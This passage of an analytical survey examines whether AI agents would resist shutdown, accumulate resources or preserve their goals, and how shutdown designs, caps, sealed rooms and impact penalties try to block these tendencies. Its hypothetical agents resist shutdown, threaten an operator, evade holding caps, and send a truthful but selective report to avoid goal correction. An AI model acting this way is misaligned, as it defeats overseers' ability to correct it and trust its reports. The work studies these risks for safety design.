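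Mao also recommends rewarding an agent separately for each episode of work, so that it gains nothing from surviving into later ones, and rewarding it for making itself easy to replace. Separate rewards shorten the period over which survival is useful, but the agent can still benefit from surviving until the current episode ends. In Mao's example, an agent that preserves human knowledge "may resist" a shutdown it considers unjustified because it could serve its goal better by continuing to run, and an operator would see the same resistance whatever the agent's reason.

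The paper's experiments measure language. Mao scored 600 texts by AI models for features such as references to the writer's own future, and found that training on 500 artificial examples shifted the scores in the intended direction. Mao notes that the study does not test whether a model trained this way would resist shutdown less. If someone solved the problem of redescription, the constraint would remove the motive but not block the action, since the agent could still disable its switch by accident or for an unrelated reason.

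### Whether agents would resist at all

All these designs respond to an expected danger. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that nobody has yet shown that this danger is likely in the cases that matter most, where an agent's actions would otherwise cause a catastrophe for humanity.

An agent whose survival would help it achieve a goal will not necessarily resist shutdown, because it may have other goals. If it also cares about what people want, a request to shut down gives it a reason not to resist. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so an agent with those goals would have reason to let people prevent one. The usual argument therefore needs assumptions about what else the agent values and how strongly. Thorstad also finds the evidence from shutdown tests on language models too limited to settle the matter, though researchers are still developing new tests, such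 as *ShutdownMod* (2026).

Thorstad makes a similar point about the formal results. An earlier theorem by Thornley concerns an agent that can press its off switch, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, the agent will prevent a press whenever it prefers the outcome it expects from staying on. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with the switch. Thorstad compares this agent with his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. He argues that the theorem describes what the agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. A request gives the agent evidence that something may be going badly wrong, and an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it has defied one.

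In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar swap rewards between states much as Turner and colleagues do, and Thorstad again objects to counting the results. Krakovna and Kramar treat every reward function compatible with the training as equally likely, as if an agent learned nothing from training about situations it has not met, but current systems often generalise well.

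The best reply is that the off switch is there for cases where training has gone wrong. Thorstad's cooperative agent already cares about people's wishes. An agent that cares only about paperclips also gets evidence of what people want from a shutdown request, but it may treat the request simply as a warning that somebody is about to press the switch. *Towards shutdownable agents* presents POST as a failsafe for agents whose other preferences have turned out badly. Thorstad can answer that an imperfect agent is still far from one so indifferent to people that it ignores an urgent warning. That is a fair objection to the claim that resistance is likely. But a designer can want protection against an unlikely failure, and anyone who claims to have blocked resistance has to show that it is blocked in the paperclip agent as well as the cooperative one.

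That protection can make an agent less useful. Thorstad describes a grid on which an agent can press a button to extend its run from two steps to five and collect more coins. An agent trained with DReST presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thornley would reply that such an agent chooses at random only between definite run lengths, and that in the uncertain conditions of real use it would make long-term investments like any other agent. It would still refuse to spend resources on extra working time, even when its owner would gladly have spent them. Locking the switch in another room avoids this drawback because it leaves the agent's preferences unchanged.

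## Resource accumulation

Resources are harder for a designer to guard than a single off switch locked in another room, because money, fuel, tools and other people's goodwill can all serve an agent's goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model gives conditions under which an agent will gather resources, and from it we can work out what a rule would have to remove to stop the agent from gathering them.

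### Regions and resources

The model divides the universe into regions, such as a factory, a forest and a town. At each step, every region is in some state, and the agent chooses an action for each region. The agent holds a set of resources and decides which to send to each region. The resources it sends determine which actions it can take there. Halting needs no resources, so the agent can always halt.

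An action changes the state of its region and returns a set of resources. If the agent sends a ladder and some fuel to the forest, it might get back the ladder and a basket of apples, but not the fuel. At the next step, the agent has all the resources the regions returned and all the resources it didn't send.

A strategy is a sequence of actions and allocations that ends with the agent halting in every region. It is feasible if, at every step, the agent holds the resources it sends and those resources allow the actions it chooses. The agent picks a feasible strategy whose final state has the highest total utility, which is the sum of utilities Uᵢ, one for each region i.

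In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a resource is anything that lets an agent take actions it otherwise couldn't. Resources therefore include technology, such as machines and techniques, as well as energy and matter.

Write Rᵢ for the resources the agent sends to region i, aᵢ for its action there, sᵢ for the region's state and Gᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ) for what comes back. An action is null if it returns nothing that the agent did not send:

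Gᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ) ⊆ Rᵢ.

Painting the factory wall is a null action, because the agent gets back its brush but not the paint. A null action can be worth taking for its effect on the region where the agent takes it, but it produces nothing the agent could use elsewhere.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources the agent sent and at least one action is not null. Picking apples with a ladder is a cheap lunch if it needs no fuel. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no starting resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare cheap lunches to solar panels, which take energy to build and later produce at least that much. Their formal definition is stricter than this comparison, because it requires each step to return what it used.

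### When an agent takes what it does not care about

Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, meaning Uᵢ is the same for every state of the region. Theorem 1 covers the case where some optimal strategy leaves free the resources needed for a cheap lunch in region i. The agent can add the cheap lunch to that strategy without losing anything, so at least one optimal strategy takes a non-null action in the region, though another may leave the region alone.

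Theorem 2 gives a condition under which every optimal strategy takes something. Let u be the highest utility the agent can reach outside region i without any resources from it. Suppose a cheap lunch in region i supplies, in time, the resources for a plan b elsewhere, and

U(b) > u.

Then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about the region, but only to a limited extent. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the highest and lowest values of Uᵢ. Every optimal strategy still takes a non-null action in region i if

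U(b) > u + Δᵢ.

In the proof, a strategy that takes nothing from the region scores at most u plus the highest value of Uᵢ. The plan that uses the region's resources scores at least U(b) plus the lowest value of Uᵢ. The inequality implies that the second total is larger.

Giving the agent some concern for the forest therefore has the same limitation as setting a penalty. The agent loses at most Δᵢ by ruining the forest, and any fixed Δᵢ is too small to protect it if the forest's resources are valuable enough elsewhere. The theorem does not imply that the forest is safe when the inequality fails.

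### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world in which every region is a row of cells. Each cell contains 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one 0 or 1 in each region, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

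In one example, a garden contains 000 and a forest contains 111. Each 1 is worth one point in the garden and w points in the forest, and the agent starts with no energy. If it uses only the garden, it can burn one cell and spend the energy on changing another to 1. Burning the third cell would leave nothing to change, so the agent can get at most one point from the garden this way. If it burns the whole forest, it can change all three garden cells to 1.

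Here u is 1, U(b) is 3 and Δ for the forest is 3w. Theorem 3 applies when 3 > 1 + 3w, which means w is less than two-thirds. The table gives the agent's best total score for each number of forest cells it burns.

| Value of a forest cell (w) | Burns none | Burns one | Burns two | Burns three | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Burn three |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3 | Burn three |
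| 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3 | Burn one |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3 | Burn one |
| 1.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 3 | Burn none |

When w is 0.8, Theorem 3 no longer applies, but the agent still burns a cell. It has a reason to spare the whole forest only if w exceeds 1. If each garden cell were worth ten points instead of one, w would have to exceed 10. The designer therefore has to know what the agent could do with the energy in every other region.

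The agent also interferes with regions it cares about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that if the agent gives a region any positive weight, it leaves at most one 0 there and burns the others or changes them to 1. People who live in the region and prefer some other pattern are unlikely to get it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI could take energy from both space and the Earth. They are answering writers who claim that it would ignore us because space contains far more energy. They say that anyone who claims the agent would leave the Earth alone must show that stripping the planet would use more resources than it yields. They think this is implausible, since a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10⁸ joules in living matter. They accept that an agent would trade with people as long as trade brought in more resources than force.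 However, they model an agent that finds the best strategy, so their results do not show which of these opportunities a less capable planner would notice.

### Removing every non-null action

The definitions also show what would block an agent from taking resources. Suppose that in region i, for every state, every allocation of resources and every action available with them,

Gᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ) ⊆ Rᵢ.

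A cheap lunch needs at least one non-null action, so region i contains no cheap lunches, and the conditions of the three theorems cannot hold there. This is true for any utility function and any strategy, optimal or not, because no action brings a resource out of the region that the agent did not send in. If every region meets the condition, the agent's holdings can shrink but never grow.

Removing all cheap lunches would not be enough to stop an agent from acquiring resources. If the agent swaps a barrel of oil for a drill, the swap is not a cheap lunch, because the oil doesn't come back, but the agent has still acquired a drill. To block acquisition, a designer would have to remove every non-null action, including fair trades.

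In the Bit Universe, this means deleting the option to burn cells in the forest. The option to change cells can stay, because changing a cell uses energy and returns none, which makes it a null action. The agent then can't get energy from the forest, whatever the value of w, and the garden in the example is never worth more than one point. The agent can still use energy from elsewhere to do useful work in the forest, such as changing 0s to 1s.

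All this depends on the regions being independent. In the model, what happens in the forest depends only on the forest's own state, what the agent does there, and what it sends there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this assumption "not entirely realistic", because the physical world isn't divided into separate regions. A well just outside a real forest could drain the water beneath the forest, even if the agent could take nothing from inside it. The guarantee therefore covers only environments in which the designer has found every action, in any region, that draws on the forest's resources.

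### Caps on holdings

A designer might prefer to limit how much an agent may hold at once rather than ban all acquisition, because an agent that can't acquire anything can't buy a spare part. A monitor can enforce this limit if it can count the agent's holdings and halt the agent.

A cap on holdings does not limit how much the agent uses over time. If the Bit Universe agent may never hold more than one unit of energy, it can still burn one forest cell, then burn the next while using the first cell's energy in the garden. It strips the forest as fast as it would without the cap, without breaking the rule. A lifetime limit of one unit from the forest would save two of the three cells, but the state would then have to record what the agent had already taken.

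The designer also has to decide what counts as a holding. The table compares three ways to write the rule for an agent that runs an online shop and has a $1,000 cap on its holdings.

| What the agent gains | Cap on its bank balance | Cap on the value of its property and contracts | Cap on everything that unlocks an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 in the bank | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| $5,000 of computing time, bought in instalments | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
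| A favour that a haulier owes it | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A customer's crane that it can operate remotely | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The agent can buy the computing time by spending $1,000 whenever its balance reaches the limit. It could also avoid the first two caps by transferring money to an ally. Only the third cap limits resources in the sense that Benson-Tilsen and Soares use in their theorems.

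The third cap is also the hardest to enforce. A monitor can read a bank balance, but the size of a favour depends on what the haulier would do if the agent asked, which the monitor cannot observe until the agent asks. The monitor could forbid the agent to request help or operate equipment from outside a fixed list, but that would be a list of permitted moves, and the agent would lose the useful favours along with the dangerous ones.

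It may be easier to limit what the agent can use than what it has. A power supply that can't deliver more than one kilowatt limits the agent's own computer, however much electricity the agent has paid for. But it doesn't limit other people's machines, such as a haulier's lorry or a customer's crane.

### A sealed room and a short horizon

A designer could arrange for outside resources to arrive too late to be useful, rather than count resources. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), and presents it as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis.

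BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. It works in episodes with a time limit. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps give no reward. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only its reward in the current episode.

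While the door is closed, the room blocks BoMAI from affecting anything outside, whatever policy it follows. This guarantee covers environments in which no information can get through the walls, and Cohen and colleagues propose a design that would stop every known way for information to travel. The short horizon means that BoMAI gains nothing from events after the door opens, because it has already received its last reward, but the horizon does not block BoMAI from affecting those events.

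| | Agent values only the current episode | Agent values later episodes too |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed room | Outside resources come too late to help | The agent can gain by persuading the operator to do something outside that raises later rewards |
| Open network connection | The agent can gain by taking control of its rewards during the episode | The agent can gain in both ways |

Cohen and colleagues discuss a variant in which the agent's score depends on how well the operator predicts events after reading the agent's text. They say that without the room, this agent would have a reason to gain power and replace the operator with a better predictor.

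In the terms of Theorem 2, the region outside the room may contain many cheap lunches, but none supplies resources in time for the agent's plan. BoMAI can still affect the outside world, since the operator eventually leaves and may act on what BoMAI wrote. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the operator could become BoMAI's agent "knowingly or unknowingly". The design therefore removes BoMAI's motive to gather outside resources but doesn't block every way of gathering them. Inside the room, BoMAI still has a reason to influence the operator, because the operator gives the rewards.

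BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could make the threat empty by doing nothing once outside. They also think threatening a catastrophe is probably not BoMAI's most credible option. The first reply is less convincing if the operator doesn't know which ordinary actions would carry out the threat.

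### The assumption behind BoMAI's theorem

BoMAI also has to learn that outside events cannot affect its reward, but its experience might fit an explanation in which they can. It could believe that its reward is the number the operator gives or the number stored in the computer's memory. Both beliefs predict the same rewards as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. If BoMAI holds the second belief, it might expect to gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the memory.

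Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour world models that need less memory to predict events during an episode. Before BoMAI has any evidence, each model's weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the number of memory cells the model needs. If β is one half, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. A model can need less memory if it represents the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. If BoMAI acts on such a model, it predicts no benefit from changing the outside world.

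Cohen and colleagues' theorem depends on what they call the Space Requirements Assumption. A model is benign if the reward it describes does not depend on any effects that BoMAI's actions in the same episode have had outside the room. The assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the world does. They prove that if this holds and nobody tampers with the computer, BoMAI probably ends up using only benign models, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

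Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence that larger environments require more memory. For each of ten tasks from a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning programs, they found the smallest neural network that scored above the median. The width of the network's largest layer generally rose with the number of variables in the task, from 8 for a task with three variables to 1,600 for one with 24.

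Cohen and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Another task with 24 variables needed a width of only 400, so the number of variables was not the only factor. The evidence is also only loosely related to the assumption, which is about adding an outside world to a model of the same room. Cohen and colleagues name a comparison of that sort as the next step, but they had found no data for it.

The theorem also describes only BoMAI's eventual behavior. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Nobody can test this directly, because BoMAI as described needs far too much computation to build. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers will be able to adapt the room and the short episodes to practical systems.

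### Penalising changes in ability

Confining an agent to a room where it can only type text would not work for a factory robot. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead proposes a penalty to guard against mistakes in the reward function. A factory robot with a faulty reward might break expensive equipment, and correcting the reward afterwards would not repair the equipment.

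Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. The designer chooses auxiliary reward functions R₁ to R_N. Let Qᵢ(a) be the most the agent could earn under Rᵢ if it took action a now, and let Qᵢ(∅) be the most it could earn if it did nothing for one step. Leaving aside a factor that adjusts for scale, the agent's reward for action a is

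R(a) − λ × (|Q₁(a) − Q₁(∅)| + … + |Q_N(a) − Q_N(∅)|),

where R is the main reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Turner's measure of power also averages over many goals, so gaining power will usually incur this penalty.

Suppose a robot can earn 5 points by delivering parcels by hand, or 8 by taking over a neighbour's forklifts and delivering them that way. The designer has chosen two auxiliary goals, stacking crates and clearing snow. Taking the forklifts would raise the most the robot could earn on each goal from 10 points to 14, while delivering by hand would change neither. With λ at 1, the penalty for taking the forklifts is 8 points, which leaves a net score of 0, so the robot delivers by hand. If the forklift deliveries earned 20 points, the net score would be 12, and the robot would take the forklifts.

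AUP therefore discourages resource gathering without blocking it. Its advantage over a cap is that nobody has to list the resources. The forklifts count even though the neighbour still owns them, because the robot could use them for other things. A favour counts for the same reason. But AUP does not penalise gathering resources that serve only the main goal. If a haulier will carry the robot's parcels but refuses to move crates or snow, the haulier's help changes neither auxiliary value, so the robot incurs no penalty for obtaining it.

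The penalty applies to losses of ability as well as gains. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that this helps avoid giving the agent an incentive to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

The designer does not need to know which other goals matter. Turner and colleagues found that AUP produced cautious but effective behaviour even when they generated the auxiliary rewards at random. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which includes this work, reports that in a few simple gridworlds the agents earned their main reward, kept other states within reach, and avoided side effects without being told what counted as one. This is good evidence that random goals can stand in for a list of harms in small worlds, but it does not establish how large λ has to be anywhere else.

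*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* makes three criticisms of the original AUP method. AUP offers no principled way to choose λ to meet a desired level of safety, and it gives no formal guarantee about how often the agent will violate a safety requirement. It also requires computing the best attainable value for every auxiliary goal, which may be hard outside small environments.

### Agents on a tight budget

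Keeping an agent short of resources can also change its behavior. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must stop working when their budget reaches zero. Rewards add to the budget and losses reduce it. The agent can never lose more than its budget, although its owner might.

One example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's goodwill. The assistant has 10 points of goodwill left and expects to give one more answer.

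| Answer | Possible outcomes | Expected score if all losses count | Expected score if it can lose at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The user would do best with the moderate answer, but the assistant chooses the very detailed one because losing 100 points is no worse for it than losing 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that a small budget can make an agent seek risk when it has little time left.

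No penalty would deter the assistant here, however large, although a large enough one can work in other settings. If the penalty for the worst outcome were 1,000 points instead of 100, the assistant would still expect to lose at most 10 and would make the same choice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to reward outcomes that the risky action can't produce. In the example, raising the reward for asking for more detail to above 9 would be enough. Deleting the very detailed answer would also work, and the designer would not have to know the budget.

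When many rounds remain, however, an assistant with a small budget keeps asking for more detail, earning one point each time, because a single bad answer could end the conversation and all its future rewards. Once its budget is large enough, it chooses whatever earns the most on average. An agent with no built-in concern for survival thus puts survival ahead of its task while its budget is small.

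These results are about running out of resources, not about caps, but a cap could keep an agent poor permanently. If the assistant could never save more than 20 points, one dissatisfied user would always be enough to shut it down. A designer who sets a low cap to prevent accumulation may therefore strengthen the agent's motive for self-preservation, unless the agent can keep running on an empty budget. Short horizons carry the opposite risk, since a short-horizon agent that could make losses on a small budget would have a reason to gamble. BoMAI avoids this because its rewards are never negative.

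Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models on a coin game. A player starts with $1 and in each round can take a safe $1 or flip a coin to win or lose $10. The game ends if the money runs out. With three rounds to play, flipping the coin is the better first choice, with an expected final total of $6.88 compared with $6.50 for taking the safe dollar, but with ten rounds the safe dollar is better.

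Three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose the coin in the short game and the safe dollar in the long one. When told to answer quickly, they chose the safe dollar in the short game too. Two models without this ability chose the safe dollar in both games. Jarne Ornia and colleagues say these tests are not meant to be statistically significant. The models had also been told to maximise their expected returns, so the answers show that some could work out the best strategy, but not what they would choose without that instruction.

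## Goal preservation

Bostrom argues that agents have reason to keep their final goals as they are. To block this strategy, a constraint has to limit what an agent does when somebody else tries to change its goals. Forbidding the agent to rewrite its own goals, which a designer might try first, helps to preserve them.

### Who changes the goal

Suppose the parcel robot's state includes a goal setting. At present the setting is "deliver parcels", and the owner can replace it with "keep the aisles clear". Three kinds of transition matter here:

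- Self-rewriting: the robot changes the setting.
- Outside rewriting: the owner or another person changes it.
- Resistance: the robot does something that makes outside rewriting less likely to happen or to work.

Resistance is the strategy that Bostrom's argument predicts.

| Transitions the designer removes | What can still happen to the goal |
|---|---|
| Self-rewriting | The owner can change it, but the robot can resist |
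| Self-rewriting and outside rewriting | It never changes |
| Resistance | The owner can change it unopposed, and the robot can change it too |

If the designer makes it impossible for the robot or anyone else to rewrite the robot's goal, the robot needs no strategy for preserving that goal, because the designer has already preserved it. The only limit that blocks the strategy is one that stops the robot from resisting changes to its goal.

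### Whether a rule can list every form of resistance

Some forms of resistance make the owner's command to change the goal fail. As with the off switch, a rule can cover these by forbidding every state in which the command would not work, whatever the cause. This covers a locked file and a changed password. It also covers a program that restores the old goal overnight, provided the rule counts a change as working only if it lasts.

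Other forms of goal preservation leave the command working but make the owner less likely to give it. They use actions that the robot needs for its job.

| Permitted action | Ordinary use | Use as resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the owner an argument | Warning that the new goal contains a mistake | Persuading the owner to keep a faulty goal |
| Finishing a job before an update | Not leaving a lorry half loaded | Accepting one job after another so that the update never comes |
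| Leaving details out of a report | Keeping the report short | Hiding evidence that the present goal is faulty |

If the new goal takes effect at noon whether or not the robot has finished, the robot can't delay the change by accepting more jobs. Cameras can limit concealment, but only of things they record. The designer could stop the robot from arguing against the change by banning every message about its goal, but the owner would then lose honest warnings too. For example, a robot told to keep the aisles clear might throw away parcels that customers are waiting for, and it could be the first to notice the problem.

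Each of these measures closes one route. As with recharging, a rule on transitions cannot forbid the purpose itself.

Mao's ban on an agent reasoning about its own continued existence does not fill this gap, because the agent may still judge modifications by how well they serve its final goal. The new goal "keep the aisles clear" serves parcel delivery badly, so the robot can object to it without considering its own survival. Mao also leaves open whether the ban would stay in place as an agent repeatedly improved itself.

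### Three ways of valuing the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) ask when an agent that can rewrite its own goal would want to do so. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the utility function the agent will use from the next step on. In a second version, the agent selects its next policy instead.

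The model lets the agent make any modification at any step. This overstates what real agents could do, but it strengthens the main result, since an agent that declines every possible modification would also decline a smaller selection. If the designer removes every option except the current utility function, the model reduces to an ordinary agent that cannot modify itself, which is an exact version of a ban on self-rewriting.

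In one of their examples, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it values the future.

A *hedonistic* agent scores future events by the utility function it will have then. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future moves as if its policy will never change. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how a modification would change its later moves.

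The table uses invented figures. Good play earns an average of 0.6 per step, aimless play earns 0.1, and γ is 0.9. The agent enters the command and makes one good move in the same step. After that, every move seems equally good to it, so it plays aimlessly.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of entering the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
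| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each type of agent. A hedonistic agent acts optimally by always installing the utility function that always gives 1, because no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ). An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only install policies that act just as well by its original utility function.

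Hibbard had earlier proved only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents, because they are indifferent to self-modification. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, but only in situations the agent actually reaches. It also assumes that the agent knows which actions modify it. The theorem covers only changes to the utility function, so the chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who won.

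All three agents have the same transitions, so whether they keep their goals depends entirely on how they value the future. A designer could therefore remove the motive for goal preservation by building a hedonistic or an ignorant agent, but both have drawbacks. A hedonistic agent may lose interest in its task and care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and it would then have a reason to stop anyone from changing its utility function back. An ignorant agent that also overlooked the effects of outside rewriting would have no reason to resist it, but it would be just as careless about damaging itself.

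The realistic agent does best at the task its designer gave it, but Everitt and colleagues warn that it will resist correction if the designer specified the task badly. Their theorem does not prove this, because their model leaves out changes made by other people, but the same arithmetic makes it plausible. If an outsider were about to enter the command, the realistic agent would expect to lose 4.5 points, so it would give up any smaller amount to prevent it.

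They describe one case in which a ban on self-rewriting would block a form of goal preservation. In this case, a designer wants an agent's utility function to change as the agent learns what people value. A realistic agent judges this learning by its present utility function, so it will want to rewrite itself into an agent that no longer learns. The designer can forbid it to alter the learning mechanism while still letting the learned goal change. But the agent could still avoid evidence it would learn from.

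### Bostrom's four exceptions

Bostrom lists four factors that can give an agent a reason to change its own final goals.

- Social signalling: an agent may lose good deals if its partners do not trust it. It could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let the partners check that it has done so.
- Social preferences: others may care what the agent's goals are, and the agent may have reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
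- Preferences about its own goals: an agent may have the final goal of becoming a compassionate agent, for example.
- Storage costs: part of a goal may take up memory but hardly ever affect a decision, so the agent saves resources by deleting it.

These exceptions are compatible with the theorem about realistic agents because the theorem's assumptions exclude them. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes does not depend on its modifications, so nobody in their model can read the agent's goal and respond to it. The theorem therefore does not cover a robot that bargains with people who can inspect its software. Everitt and colleagues also assume that utility does not depend on modifications, so the agent cannot have preferences about its own goals, and they ignore the resources needed to store a goal.

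The claim that agents will preserve their goals therefore cannot hold in all environments. An agent that rewrites its goal in front of a trading partner may be in one of the exceptional environments, whether or not it is under a constraint. If the agent moves to a place where nobody can read its goals, it no longer has that reason to change them.

Social signalling also depends on whether others can check the change. If they can observe only the agent's behaviour, the agent may find it easier to act as if it had adopted the new goal than to adopt it. Its desire for trust would then lead it to conceal its original goal instead of changing it.

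People change their goals too, and it can be hard to say whether an exception applies. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child, whom they don't particularly value yet but expect to value for its own sake. They might already have the final goal of becoming a person who cares in that way, or they might want the experience of being a parent, which involves the change in goals.

### The timing problem

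Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that even in ordinary cases, rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's goals) from ends-rationality (choosing goals for good reasons). Advocates of instrumental convergence rely on means-rationality because they want their thesis to cover agents with any final goal, however odd. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning the goal does not violate this requirement.

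In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants the wall to be blue, and she does no painting. According to them, she has not been means-irrational on either day.

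The obvious reply is that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows that she won't finish it unless she keeps the goal. Southan and colleagues answer that she can fail to achieve the goal only after she has given it up, when it is no longer her goal. Critics respond that Marian is irrational because she neglects the means to her goal on the first day, not because she later fails to achieve it.

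The critics' argument is stronger when the goal is about the world. If on the first day Marian wants the wall to be blue, an unfinished wall is a bad outcome by that standard, whatever she wants later. Southan and colleagues' argument is stronger if an agent is bound by a goal only while it has that goal. In the formal terms above, the critics have in mind a realistic agent, which scores the whole future by its present goal. Southan and colleagues argue that abandoning a goal breaks no rule of means-rationality. They don't assume a hedonistic agent or claim that an agent would gain by abandoning its goal.

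A common interpretation of means-end rationality gives them some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that, on this "wide-scope" reading, an agent who has an end but does not intend the necessary means can comply by dropping the end, as well as by intending the means or no longer believing that they are necessary. But the entry also reports the objection that these responses do not all seem equally rational, since giving up the belief seems worse than the other two.

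Even if Marian is rational at every moment, she might not be rational overall. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Suppose Marian starts a new wall every morning and loses interest every night. She never neglects a goal while she has it, but after a year she has no finished walls. Andreou was not writing about goal preservation in machines, but the idea casts doubt on any argument that an agent is rational overall because it is never irrational at a given moment.

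### If the timing problem is sound

Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. Their argument therefore doesn't dispute Bostrom's claim that goal preservation is useful, but it weakens the inference that rational agents will preserve their goals. It is also compatible with Gallow's finding that agents with random desires are biased towards preserving them, because an agent that tends to keep its goals need not be irrational when it drops them.

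A designer who wants to prevent agents from resisting changes to their goals still has just as much work to do. If an agent can rationally abandon its goal, it can also rationally protect it, and some agents will. Engineers might also build agents that evaluate the whole future by their present goal, because such agents pursue long tasks reliably.

The argument also gives designers a new reason to forbid self-rewriting. If rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, a designer who has given an agent a good goal can't rely on the agent's rationality to preserve it. A ban on self-rewriting would prevent the agent from discarding the goal.

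### An owner who can always rewrite the goal

Suppose the parcel robot works for 100 steps and delivers one parcel per step. Its owner can replace its goal from a console at any time, and nothing the robot does can block, delay or undo the change. The designer has therefore ruled out every form of resistance that would make a command fail.

The robot has been leaving parcels in front of a fire exit. After step 50, the owner reads its report and decides whether to change its goal to "keep the aisles clear". If the goal is changed, the robot will deliver no more parcels. The owner changes the goal with probability 0.8 if the report mentions the fire exit and 0.1 if it doesn't. Both reports contain only true statements, and the robot may send either.

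A realistic robot counts parcels, including those it would or would not deliver after the change. The full report is worth

50 + 0.2 × 50 = 60,

and the short one is worth

50 + 0.9 × 50 = 95.

The robot sends the short report. The owner could have changed the goal at any point in the run by pressing a key, so "the owner's commands always work" is true at every step. But the robot has still cut the chance of a goal change from 80% to 10%.

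The owner can reduce or remove this advantage by relying less on the report. In the table, an inspector who visits the warehouse always sees the blocked exit and tells the owner. The owner then changes the goal with probability 0.8, whatever the report contains.

| Arrangement | Chance of a change, full report | Chance of a change, short report | Value of full report | Value of short report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
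| Owner relies on the report | 0.8 | 0.1 | 60 | 95 |
| Inspector visits half the time | 0.8 | 0.45 | 60 | 77.5 |
| Inspector always visits | 0.8 | 0.8 | 60 | 60 |
| Owner always changes the goal | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Owner never changes the goal | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In the last three rows, the wording of the report does not affect the goal. But an owner who always changes the goal will replace good goals as well as faulty ones, and if the owner never changes it, the robot keeps a faulty goal without having to resist. A utility indifference correction of 50 parcels after a change would make both reports worth 100 in every row, although the robot could still send the short one.

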